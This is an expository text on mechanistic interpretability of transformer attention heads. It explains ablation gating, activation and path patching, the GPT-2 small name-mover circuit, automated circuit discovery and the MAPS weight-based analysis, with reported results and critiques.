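The first term penalises poor predictions of the target text $y$. In the second term, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, not the divisor above. Its inverse, $\sigma^{-1}$, increases with the gate, and clipping keeps the term from dominating. A positive $\lambda$ pushes gates towards 1, and a negative $\lambda$ pushes them towards 0.

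The researchers first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$. Starting from those gates, they run two separate fits, one with positive $\lambda$ to get $G^+$ and one with negative $\lambda$ to get $G^-$. They assign each head a role based on how its gate responds to positive and negative $\lambda$.

| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Predicted effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ | performance falls |
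| Interfering | low | low | $1 - G^+$ | performance rises |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ | no change |

For example, a head with $G^+ = 0.97$ and $G^- = 0.03$ scores 0.03 for facilitation, 0.03 for interference and 0.94 for irrelevance. The irrelevance score is high because the head's gate follows whichever pressure is applied.

For the interchangeable heads, $G^+$ would be high for both, since closing either gate gains nothing. In the other fit, one gate can close without hurting performance, but the other then stays open because the model depends on the remaining head. The method would label one head facilitating and the other irrelevant, and a different random seed might swap the labels. Repeating the fit can therefore reveal a redundancy that ablating one head at a time misses.

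Nam and colleagues fitted gates to the heads of four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on syntax, commonsense and mathematics tasks, with ten random seeds each. Across all the tasks, 84.0 percent of heads scored at least 0.5 for facilitation or interference in at least one seed, but far fewer had the same role in every seed.

| Task | Facilitating in at least one seed | Facilitating in all ten | Interfering in all ten |
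|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 68–73% | 0.7–1.5% | 0–0.2% |
| Commonsense | 57–75% | 3.0–4.5%, but 18.7% in the 8B model | 0–0.6% |
| Mathematics | 74–81% | 18–38% | 0.1–1.3% |

Nam and colleagues conclude that models contain many overlapping sets of heads that can each do a task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. Heads seem harder to replace in mathematics, where about 53 percent had a facilitation score of at least 0.5, compared with 26 percent for syntax and 27 percent for commonsense.

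The 84.0 percent figure calls for some caution because it can only grow with more seeds. A head with a 17 percent chance of qualifying in each of ten independent fits would qualify at least once about 84 percent of the time. The counts alone can't show how much of the variation comes from real alternative circuits and how much from noise in the fitting.

To check the roles, Nam and colleagues switched individual heads on and off while keeping the other gates at their $G^+$ values. Removing facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, removing irrelevant ones changed little, and removing interfering ones made it more likely. This supports the labels in the gated model but doesn't guarantee that removing an interfering head from the intact model would help.

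The researchers also compared the gates with causal mediation analysis, which moves a head's output between matched prompts to test a specific hypothesis. In one set of tasks, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct had to infer a rule, such as giving a word's opposite, from ten examples. The researchers shuffled the example answers to remove the rule, then inserted each head's output from the unshuffled prompt, one head at a time, to see which heads restored the correct answer. In another set, they looked for heads that handle abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB.

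In both sets, the heads that causal mediation identified had significantly higher facilitation scores than the rest. Each head's score in this comparison was its highest across 10 or 20 fits, which is a generous rule because most heads are facilitating in at least one fit. Nam and colleagues describe the two methods as complementary. Causal mediation misses many relevant heads but rarely includes an irrelevant one, while gating finds more heads but also produces more false positives.

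A contrastive version of the method separates parts of a task by fitting one set of gates to preserve performance on one form of the task while destroying it on another. Nam and colleagues compared prompts that give ten examples with prompts that state the instruction and give one example. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the sixth task was turning singular words into plurals, accuracy changed as follows:

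| Gates fitted to preserve | Accuracy with ten examples | Accuracy with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from examples | 98% → 92% | 98% → 0% |
| Following instructions | 98% → 0% | 98% → 21% |

The gates separated the two abilities cleanly in the first row, but in the second they also destroyed most of the ability they were meant to preserve. Performance on the preserved form held up for four of the six tasks with examples and three of the six with instructions. The two abilities therefore seem to use partly different heads, but how separable they are depends on the task.

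### What ablation leaves open

Even when removing a head has a large and specific effect, that doesn't show what the head computes. When Bair and colleagues zeroed five heads in Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about 60 percentage points, while the average on four general tests fell by only 1. The model clearly needed those heads for mathematics. But it performed poorly when the researchers kept the task-specific heads and removed most of the others, so the task-specific heads weren't sufficient on their own.

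Testing a single task can also suggest the wrong label. Zeroing head 1.29 in Llama 3.1 8B lowered the model's mathematics score by 81 points, and that result alone would make it look like a mathematics head. But scores also fell by 63 points on writing code and 38 on the general tests, and on GSM8K the model often just repeated one sentence from its reasoning.

Heads 16.21 and 15.13 in the same model are better candidates, since removing them together lowered the GSM8K score by 35 points. Ablation doesn't show a difference between their roles, but an earlier study of arithmetic found that 16.21 tends to attend to the first number in a sum and 15.13 to the second.

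## How does path patching trace which heads feed which?

Removing a head can hurt the model's prediction through any later component that uses the head's output. Patching narrows down which components are involved. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies some activations from one run into the other, and measures how the prediction changes.

### Activation patching

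Activation patching needs a clean prompt on which the model shows the behaviour, a corrupted prompt that changes the answer but little else, and a metric that turns the model's output into a number. For the task with John and Mary, these could be:

- Clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Corrupted: "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to"
- Metric: the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John"

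The corrupted prompt has the same grammar, but no name appears twice, so nothing marks one name as the right answer.

After running both prompts and storing every head's output, the researcher can patch in two directions. In *noising*, the researcher reruns the clean prompt but replaces one head's output with its output from the corrupted prompt, which is the same as counterfactual ablation. If the metric falls, the behaviour required something in the head's clean output that is missing from its corrupted output. In *denoising*, the researcher reruns the corrupted prompt but replaces one head's output with its clean output. If the metric recovers, that output is sufficient to restore the behaviour, given everything the two prompts have in common.

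The two directions can disagree. Suppose that only heads A and B carry the signal, and the researcher patches A alone.

| The model answers correctly if | Noising A | Denoising A |
|---|---|---|
| either head has the clean signal | no change | restores the answer |
| both heads have the clean signal | destroys the answer | no change |

Like ablation, noising one head at a time misses heads that can substitute for each other, while denoising one head at a time misses heads that only work together. A head may therefore still matter even if one of these tests shows no effect.

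In both directions, activation patching measures a total effect. (Terminology varies here. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, call the same measurement a direct effect.)

### Patching a single connection

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure the effect of one head, the sender, on one later component, the receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of another head, or the final residual stream, which determines the logits. The procedure has five steps.

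1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and store all the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again, giving the sender its corrupted output and holding every other head at its clean output. MLP layers and layer normalisation recompute as usual.
3. Record what the receiver would now compute, such as its new query vector.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with the sender back to normal. Insert the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it respond.
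5. Compare the metric with its value on the unmodified clean run, and average over many prompt pairs.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks any route that passes through a third head. It doesn't block routes through MLP layers, so a "direct" path in this method can pass through them. Direct logit attribution excludes those routes.

In a hypothetical model, head A outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Heads B and C each copy A's output. The metric is 0.5A + 2B + C, so it equals 3.5 on the clean prompt.

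| What the researcher patches | Metric | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| A's output, for all later components | 0 | 3.5 |
| Only the path from A to the logits | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Only the path from A to B | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Only the path from A to C | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Activation patching shows that A matters, and path patching shows that it matters mostly through B. The three falls add up to 3.5 only because this model is linear, and in a real model they generally won't add up this way.

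### From the answer back to the names

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair has three possible connections (query, key and value). Wang and colleagues avoided testing them all by starting at the logits and working backwards, looking only for heads that fed the ones they had already found.

The prompts came from 15 templates, and the corrupted versions replaced the names with three unrelated ones. On 100,000 clean prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

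With the logits as the receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the difference sharply, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. The first three put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" from the final position. This suggested that they copy the name they attend to, but path patching doesn't test that. On its own, it only identifies important heads, as *The Same But Different* (2024) points out.

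Wang and colleagues therefore ran a separate copying test. They took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix, which simulates the head attending only to that name. The same name was among the five highest logits in more than 95 percent of 1,000 samples for each of the three heads, but in under 20 percent for an average head, so they called the three *name movers*. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 passed the same test with the sign of the OV matrix flipped (98 percent, against 12 percent for an average head), so they called these two *negative name movers*.

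To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John", Wang and colleagues looked at the name movers' queries. The keys at "Mary" can't contain much about the task, because the model processes that position before it reaches the repeated name. They found four heads that affect the queries: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four paths at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues named the four *S-inhibition heads* because these heads inhibit attention to the subject, John.

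The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John". They could be passing on the name to avoid or the position to avoid. To separate these possibilities, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from prompts that changed the name, the position or both. The table gives the resulting logit difference.

| | Original position | Inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
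| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Here "inverted" means the signal points to Mary instead of John. Inverting the position alone makes the model prefer "John", while inverting the name alone only halves the difference. The six results fit $2.31p + 0.99t$ fairly well, where $p$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the inverted one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted name.

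But the S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so some earlier head must write its position into the residual stream at the second. Path patching to their value inputs identified four such heads: duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0, and induction heads 5.5 and 6.9. Replacing all four heads' outputs with those from prompts where the repeated name's positions were changed did at least 88 percent as much damage as the same replacement for the S-inhibition heads. Using prompts that changed the name but kept its positions had almost no effect.

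The last step traced the induction heads' keys at "went", the token after the first "John", to previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11. The complete circuit also includes three weaker heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which have less regular attention patterns and act on the S-inhibition heads' keys.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
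| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final position | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final position | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final position | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final position | varies |

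When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, self-repair kept the logit difference high. They then repeated the first step to find backup name movers, choosing the eight heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2 percent, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers.

Two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't be backups in the sense of reacting to the loss of the name movers. They are in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9, and a layer before 10.0, so they receive the same input whether or not the name movers are working. Their output can't change, although later MLP layers and the final normalisation may alter its effect. For the same reason, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* left both out of its test of how heads respond when 9.6 and 9.9 change.

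### How complete is the circuit?

A list of heads found by tracing backwards could still leave out something important or include heads that do nothing, so Wang and colleagues tested theirs on three criteria. They removed heads by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over the three-name prompts. They calculated the averages separately for each template to preserve information about grammar. The circuit includes each head only at particular positions, so the tests also remove the head at all other positions.

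*Faithfulness* measures how well the circuit works on its own. With every other head removed, the circuit kept 87 percent of the full model's logit difference of 3.56.

*Completeness* measures whether the circuit and the full model still match after losing the same heads. If a model had two interchangeable circuits, an explanation containing only one would be faithful but incomplete, because removing that circuit would leave nothing in the explanation while the full model kept working. Wang and colleagues' circuit did well when they removed random heads or a whole class of heads. But a greedy search for the worst case found sets whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't explain what they had in common.

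*Minimality* means that every head contributes. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that also removing this one would have an effect. Removing each of the 26 heads this way changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of its original value, though some changed it by little more than that.

A smaller circuit shows that faithfulness is a weak test. It leaves out the backups, the negative name movers and the three irregular heads, but the logit difference of its 13 heads is still within 0.1 of the full model's. That is closer than the 26-head circuit gets, perhaps because the backups would have raised the difference and the negative heads would have lowered it. But the smaller circuit did worse on completeness when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads.

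Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model suppresses whichever name occurs twice, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small ranked "John" above "Mary" on 23 percent of prompts, compared with 0.4 percent when the added sentence was about John.

The circuit does not cover the MLP layers, which stay intact in all these tests. Removing any one MLP layer other than the first did little harm, but removing all but the first at once reversed the model's preference.

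### Testing a whole set of paths

Path patching as described so far tests one sender at a time. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to claims about any set of paths from the input to the output. Consider a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to the stream. Writing out the whole computation and giving each occurrence of the input its own label produces

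$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Each label now stands for one path. For example, $x_3$ goes through both layers and $x_0$ skips both. If all four are the same prompt, $G$ is the original network. A hypothesis names the paths that matter, and the test feeds the clean prompt to those and a corrupted prompt to the rest. The output should then stay the same. The score is

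$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change when only the other paths are corrupted}}{\text{average change when all the paths are corrupted}}$$

The researchers used path patching to test the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers. In that account, the induction head's key depends only on a previous-token head, and its query and value depend only on the tokens at their own positions. For two induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6, they measured how much of the heads' contribution this account explained, then added paths to cover what it missed.

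| Hypothesis | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 28.2% |
| Also include what first-layer heads write about the token at their own position | 48.6% |
| Also match on the last three tokens instead of one | 55.2% |
| Also let head 1.5's keys depend on the attended token itself | 73.5% |

The last addition came from looking at individual words where the hypothesis failed. Head 1.5 seemed to copy some tokens, such as names, because they had already appeared and were likely to recur, regardless of the preceding token. So even in this small model, the standard account leaves out most of what two clear induction heads contribute on ordinary text.

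A high proportion explained shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but they may not be complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical voters, where any majority explains every result perfectly even though the other voters also take part.

### Automating the search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the backward search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole network, $G$, and goes through the components from last to first. At each one, it tries replacing each incoming connection with its value on a corrupted prompt. If $H$ is the circuit so far and $H_{new}$ is the circuit without that connection, ACDC removes the connection for good when

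$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H_{new}) - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how far a circuit's predictions are from the full model's, and the researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$. Removals are permanent, so the order of testing can matter. If two heads are interchangeable, ACDC would tend to discard the one it tests first and keep the other.

On a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On the John and Mary task, one run recovered only heads that belong to the published circuit. But that run missed the negative name movers, which ACDC found only with very small thresholds. When Conmy and colleagues had ACDC maximise the logit difference instead, it didn't find them at all, because removing a head that opposes the right answer increases the difference.

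The search is also slow, since each connection needs its own test. *APP* (2025) reports that circuit discovery still takes a lot of computation, and speeds up path patching with pruning suited to the task.

*Attribution patching* replaces the separate tests with one estimate for every component at once. If $h$ is a head's output and $\mathcal{L}$ is the metric, the estimated effect of noising the head is

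$$(h_{corrupted} - h_{clean})^T\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}$$

with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many heads the model has. The estimate assumes that the metric keeps changing at the same rate all the way from the clean output to the corrupted one.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two common ways that gradient estimates make important components look unimportant. One affects queries and keys when attention is saturated. Suppose one key scores 6 and the only other scores 0, so the first gets a weight of 0.998. The softmax is almost flat there, so the gradient predicts that lowering the score from 6 to 0 would reduce the weight by 0.015. The true reduction is 0.498.

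The other arises when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a head adds 1.0 to the metric directly but subtracts 0.9 through its influence on later layers, its total effect is 0.1. A small error that puts the indirect effect at −1.0 makes the estimated total effect zero.

Kramár and colleagues' improved version, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax exactly for queries and keys. To deal with cancellation, it repeats the estimate with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero, then averages the sizes of the results. This requires an extra backward pass for every layer. They tested the method on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, where it found the most important components with much less computation than patching each in turn. They recommend checking the highest estimates with real activation patching, which exposes false positives. To look for false negatives,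 they patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate how large a missed effect could still be.

All of this treats activation patching as the correct answer, so even a perfect estimate would miss a head that another head can replace.

### How results depend on the setup

A patch can only reveal information that differs between the two prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which it usually completes with another number. They suspected that heads 5.6 and 6.1 help it recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. Swapping in a different number for either head left the probability of a numerical completion at about 88 percent. Adding random noise to the number instead, so that it no longer looked like one, lowered it to 82.5 percent for 5.6 and 83.9 percent for 6.1. The heads therefore seem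 to help the model recognise that the token is a number, regardless of which number it is.

The choice of metric also affects which circuit path patching finds. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) measures the logits of different objects to find separate circuits for an object that the text describes and an object that is later put somewhere.

Conmy and colleagues measured how much such choices affect automated searches, using the published John and Mary circuit as the correct answer. In the table, a score of 1 means a method ranks every connection in that circuit above all others, and 0.5 is chance. The gradient score is almost the same as attribution patching.

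| Metric | Replacement values | ACDC | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the full model's predictions | corrupted prompt | 0.869 | 0.789 |
| Logit difference | corrupted prompt | 0.589 | 0.836 |
| Distance from the full model's predictions | zeros | 0.539 | 0.792 |

ACDC is the better method in the top row and much worse in the other two. No setting is best everywhere. On two tiny models that researchers had built from known programs, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did badly when it used activations from corrupted prompts. For GPT-2 small, the circuit treated as correct is a human reconstruction with 1,041 connections, which may contain mistakes.

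*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) addressed part of this problem by comparing noise with outputs from another prompt, logit difference with probability, and patches to one layer with patches to several. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices: how finely to divide the model, whether to patch components or connections, what value to insert, at which tokens, in which direction, and whether to patch the circuit or everything outside it. The seven earlier studies it reviews each combined these choices differently. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to small changes in these choices.

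A researcher can test a circuit by noising everything outside it or by denoising everything inside it. Both methods test whether the circuit is enough to do the task. But when the researcher restores the clean outputs of the circuit's heads in a corrupted run, those outputs can also travel along connections outside the circuit. Noising every *connection* outside the circuit prevents this. Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by removing whole heads. The 87 percent figure is therefore better evidence for the list of heads than for the connections between them.

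### Do the same heads turn up elsewhere?

Naming a head's role is of little use if the head plays that role in only one artificial task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo and colleagues, 2023) compared the John and Mary task with Colored Objects, in which the model names the colour of one of several objects. The tasks share little wording, but both require choosing one of several candidates from the text. About 78 percent of the heads in the circuits were the same, and the two circuits worked in largely the same way. This suggests that heads such as the name movers have a more general role than copying people's names, at least in tasks that involve a similar choice.

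Other models may not perform this task the way GPT-2 small does. When Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, they again found a few heads with a strong direct effect on the logits, but not all of them attended to the names. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) tested the task in six models by deleting a small set of directions from the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, deleting them at the second "John" alone reduced performance almost to chance (0.52 on a scale where chance is 0.5), as expected if the information about the repetition collects there. In GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, the same deletion left scores of 0.76 to 0.88, and the researchers had to delete directions at the final position as well. Deleting more directions at a single position was enough in some of these models, but not in GPT-2 large or Llama 3.1.

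*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads sufficient for the task by its own measure. In GPT-2 small, no single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466, but three of the four S-inhibition heads together passed a cutoff of 0.9. Raising the cutoff to 0.95 increased the set to four heads. Such a small set needn't contradict the list of 26, which also includes the heads that supply the S-inhibition heads with information and those that act on their output. In five other models with the same design but different random seeds, two or three heads were enough at the higher cutoff.

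Researchers now apply the method to larger models and harder tasks, usually with shortcuts. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) scored connections only between heads it had already identified as important. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) used a five-stage greedy search to study how Gemma 9B tracks things that change during a text. Keeping 38 of the model's 672 heads gave 0.89 accuracy, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads.

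Tan and colleagues used interpretability tools to find the heads in Qwen3-1.7B that matter most for retrieving information from long texts. They kept ordinary attention in those heads and replaced it in the rest with a form that needs less computation. With seven modified heads for every ordinary one, the model performed about as well overall as a design that mixed whole layers, with three modified layers for every ordinary one.

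Comparisons with random heads are especially important in these larger searches. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) requires its patches to outperform patches to the same number of random heads outside the circuit. They must also outperform patches to the same heads taken from a prompt that follows the same rule with unrelated tokens, which tests whether the effect depends on the tokens themselves.

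*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) shows why it matters to compare results with random heads. It studies cases where a suggested answer in the prompt changes a model's choice, and it identifies "reader" heads that attend to the suggestion and later "writer" heads that pass on its influence. Patching three readers reversed 17 of 76 changed answers, while patching three random heads from nearby layers reversed 10. When the researchers held the writers fixed, the random heads reversed only 3, so much of their effect had also gone through the writers. The path from readers to writers is real, but other heads in those layers also affect the answer through the writers.

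## Can every head's operations be read from its weights automatically?

The eigenvalue score summarizes the billions of entries in a head's OV table as a single measure of whether the head copies. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) introduced MAPS, a framework that searches the tables of all of a model's heads for many other operations. MAPS can look for relations that a researcher has listed in advance or identify what each head does most strongly. Neither search requires running the model on text.

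### Scoring a relation

MAPS uses the full OV circuit, in which each column lists how attending to one token changes every logit. For most models, it first passes the token embeddings through the first MLP layer, as Wang and colleagues did in their copying test. A relation is a list of token pairs, such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo) for "country to capital". The relation score is the share of pairs whose second token is among the $k$ tokens that the head promotes most when it attends to the first:

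$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[\,t \in \text{top}_k(M_s)\,\right]$$

Here $D_R$ is the list of pairs, $M_s$ is the column for token $s$, and the term after the sum is 1 if $t$ is in the top $k$ and 0 otherwise. MAPS flips the sign of the column to find heads that suppress the second token.

Elhelo and Geva set $k$ to 10 for most relations, but to 1 for copying. For Llama 3.1 they raised these values to 25 and 3, because its larger vocabulary has more versions of each word. They counted a head as implementing a relation if its score reached 15 percent.

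Suppose a researcher looks up each of ten capitals in its country's column and finds that they rank 1st, 3rd, 8th, 11th, 14th, 27th, 52nd, 96th, 640th and 2,310th.

| $k$ | Capitals in the top $k$ | Score | Reaches 15%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | no |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | yes |
| 25 | 5 | 50% | yes |

The cutoff is lenient. The country list for the Pythia models has 32 pairs, so a head needs only five hits to pass. Still, five hits are very unlikely by chance, since ten tokens are only 0.02 percent of a vocabulary of 50,000.

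A more serious worry is that related words have similar embeddings, which might produce hits whatever the head does. Elhelo and Geva checked this by scoring random matrices whose entries had the same mean and spread as the real ones. In five of the six models, no random matrix reached the cutoff for any relation. In GPT-2 xl, five did, compared with 250 of its 1,200 real heads. (The random matrices didn't have the low rank of a real OV circuit, so the comparison isn't perfect.)

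### Do the scores match what the heads do?

The researchers tested 20 relations in GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, two Pythia models and two Llama 3.1 models. The relations covered simple text operations, factual knowledge, grammar and translation. Both words in a pair had to be single tokens, so some relations had too few pairs to test in some models.

For the first test, they ran prompts such as "This is a document about England", multiplied each head's output at the last word by the unembedding matrix, and checked whether "London" was in the top $k$. This gave every head a second score, based on its actual output. They ran the test once with the head's normal attention and once with the last word attending only to itself. The table shows how well the two scores correlate across the heads of Llama 3.1 8B.

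| Relation | Attending only to the word | Normal attention | Highest relation score of any head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| First letter of a word | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Last letter of a word | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Product to company | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Job to workplace | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The first column of correlations is less impressive than it looks. If a head attends only to "England", its output is its OV matrix applied to the residual stream at "England". The relation score applies the same matrix to a stand-in for that stream, so the test mainly checks whether the stand-in is good enough. It usually is, even for words of several tokens. In 53 of 64 comparisons across three models, the correlation for such words was at most 0.05 lower than for single-token words.

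Normal attention is the harder test. Elhelo and Geva take the drop for last letters as a sign that a head may switch operations depending on the context, though it may also attend to a different word. Drops were sometimes larger in other models. For copying in Pythia 6.9B, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.45. Some correlations are low because no head in the model implements the relation well.

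The second test was causal. For each relation, the researchers gave the model prompts that require it, such as "The capital of France is", and zeroed the highest-scoring heads at the last position. They compared the result with zeroing the same number of random heads, and with the effect of zeroing the relation heads on unrelated control tasks. These are some of the accuracies for Pythia 12B:

| Relation | Heads zeroed | Of which reach 15% | Intact | Relation heads zeroed | Random heads zeroed | Control tasks |
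|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 75 | 31 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
| Year to following year | 56 | 22 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| Adjective to comparative | 150 | 28 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.63 |
| Copying | 150 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.88 |

The result for capitals is striking because the same 75 heads made no difference to the control tasks. But 44 of them score below the 15 percent cutoff, so the experiment supports the ranking of heads more than the cutoff itself. The damage was much less specific for comparatives. The control tasks are a more convincing comparison than the random heads, because the random heads came from anywhere in the model, while relation heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers.

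The effects were often weaker in Llama 3.1. Zeroing 19 heads in the 8B model cut accuracy on capitals from 0.89 to 0.22, but zeroing 54 heads for English-to-Spanish translation raised accuracy from 0.94 to 0.97. In the 70B model, zeroing 154 heads for turning nouns into pronouns left accuracy at 0.98. Other components may have supplied the answer, or the heads may not have been performing these operations. This experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

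### Known heads, new heads and heads with several relations

In GPT-2 small, MAPS recovered all three name movers and both negative name movers, and found 25 other heads with similar operations. The paper's appendix reports 21 additional name copiers, six of which Wang and colleagues had already listed as backups. In GPT-2 medium, MAPS recovered the name-copying and capital heads in the circuits that Merullo and colleagues had traced, and found 31 more name copiers and 15 more capital heads.

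These additions don't mean the earlier circuits were wrong. Head 8.11 in GPT-2 small has a name-copying score of 0.88, but when the prompt was "This is a document about" followed by a name, the name was the head's top output only 23 percent of the time. This rose to 92 percent when the prompt first gave examples of names paired with themselves. The head can copy names, but in many contexts it attends to something else.

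Many heads also passed the cutoff for several relations. Elhelo and Geva counted the classified heads that had relations, including suppressed ones, from more than one of the four categories.

| Model | Share of classified heads in several categories |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 29% |
| Pythia 6.9B and 12B | 20% each |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 11% each |

They conclude that the share generally falls as models grow, and suggest that grouped-query attention might explain why Llama 3.1 8B is an exception. The table only weakly supports an effect of size. In both the Pythia and Llama families, the larger model has the same share as the smaller one, and models from different families also differ in training data, vocabulary and the value of $k$.

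Counting the relations a head implements can overstate how many separate operations it performs. A head that responds to "France" by promoting everything French could be counted as implementing both the country-to-capital and country-to-language relations, even though it performs one loose operation. Requiring relations from different categories reduces this problem, since both of these belong to the knowledge category.

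### Describing a head without a list of relations

The 20 relations leave about four fifths of the heads in GPT-2 xl without a label. For the second kind of search, MAPS starts from the head and finds the tokens it affects most. It measures how much the OV circuit lengthens or shortens each token's embedding $e_t$:

$$\sigma_t = \frac{\|W_{OV}\,e_t\|}{\|e_t\|}$$

Dividing by the original length matters because some embeddings are much longer than others. If a head turns one token's vector of length 4 into one of length 6, and another token's vector of length 1 into one of length 3, the ratios are 1.5 and 3, so the second token ranks higher despite its shorter output. Taking the largest entries in the whole table would favour tokens with long embeddings, and those entries might all come from a few columns.

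MAPS takes the 30 tokens with the highest ratios and lists the five outputs that the head promotes most for each. It then prompts GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to describe the pattern, or to answer "Unclear" if there isn't one. For example, head 16.11 in Pythia 6.9B maps "week" to "month", "month" to "year" and "years" to "decade". GPT-4o described this pattern as extending periods of time. Head 26.2 in GPT-2 xl maps "Jedi" to "lightsaber" and "Klingon" to "starship".

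GPT-4o described a pattern in 62 percent of the 2,224 heads in these two models. The rate was 60 to 96 percent in the middle and upper layers, but 20 to 60 percent in the early and final layers.

Five graduate students checked a random sample of 272 heads and judged that, for 80 percent of them, GPT-4o had correctly recognised whether there was a pattern. In 87 percent of its mistakes, or about 17 percent of all the sampled heads, GPT-4o described a pattern that the students couldn't see. If the sample is typical, over a quarter of the heads in the 62 percent have a description but no visible pattern.

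When there was a pattern, GPT-4o described it 95 percent of the time, and the students rated fewer than 2 percent of its descriptions as poor. But they saw the descriptions while judging, which may have made them more inclined to agree. The causal tests covered only the predefined relations, so nobody has shown that a model relies on the operations GPT-4o described.

### What MAPS can't find

MAPS doesn't analyze the QK circuit, so it can show what a head would write but not when. At best, it would label an induction head, a name mover and the rhyming head in Claude Haiku 3.5 all as copying.

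MAPS also misses operations based on position, because no list of word pairs can express "one place to the left". Elhelo and Geva say it would probably overlook idioms too. MAPS can handle a country whose name takes several tokens, but only by assuming that the head treats that name like the single-token names on the list.

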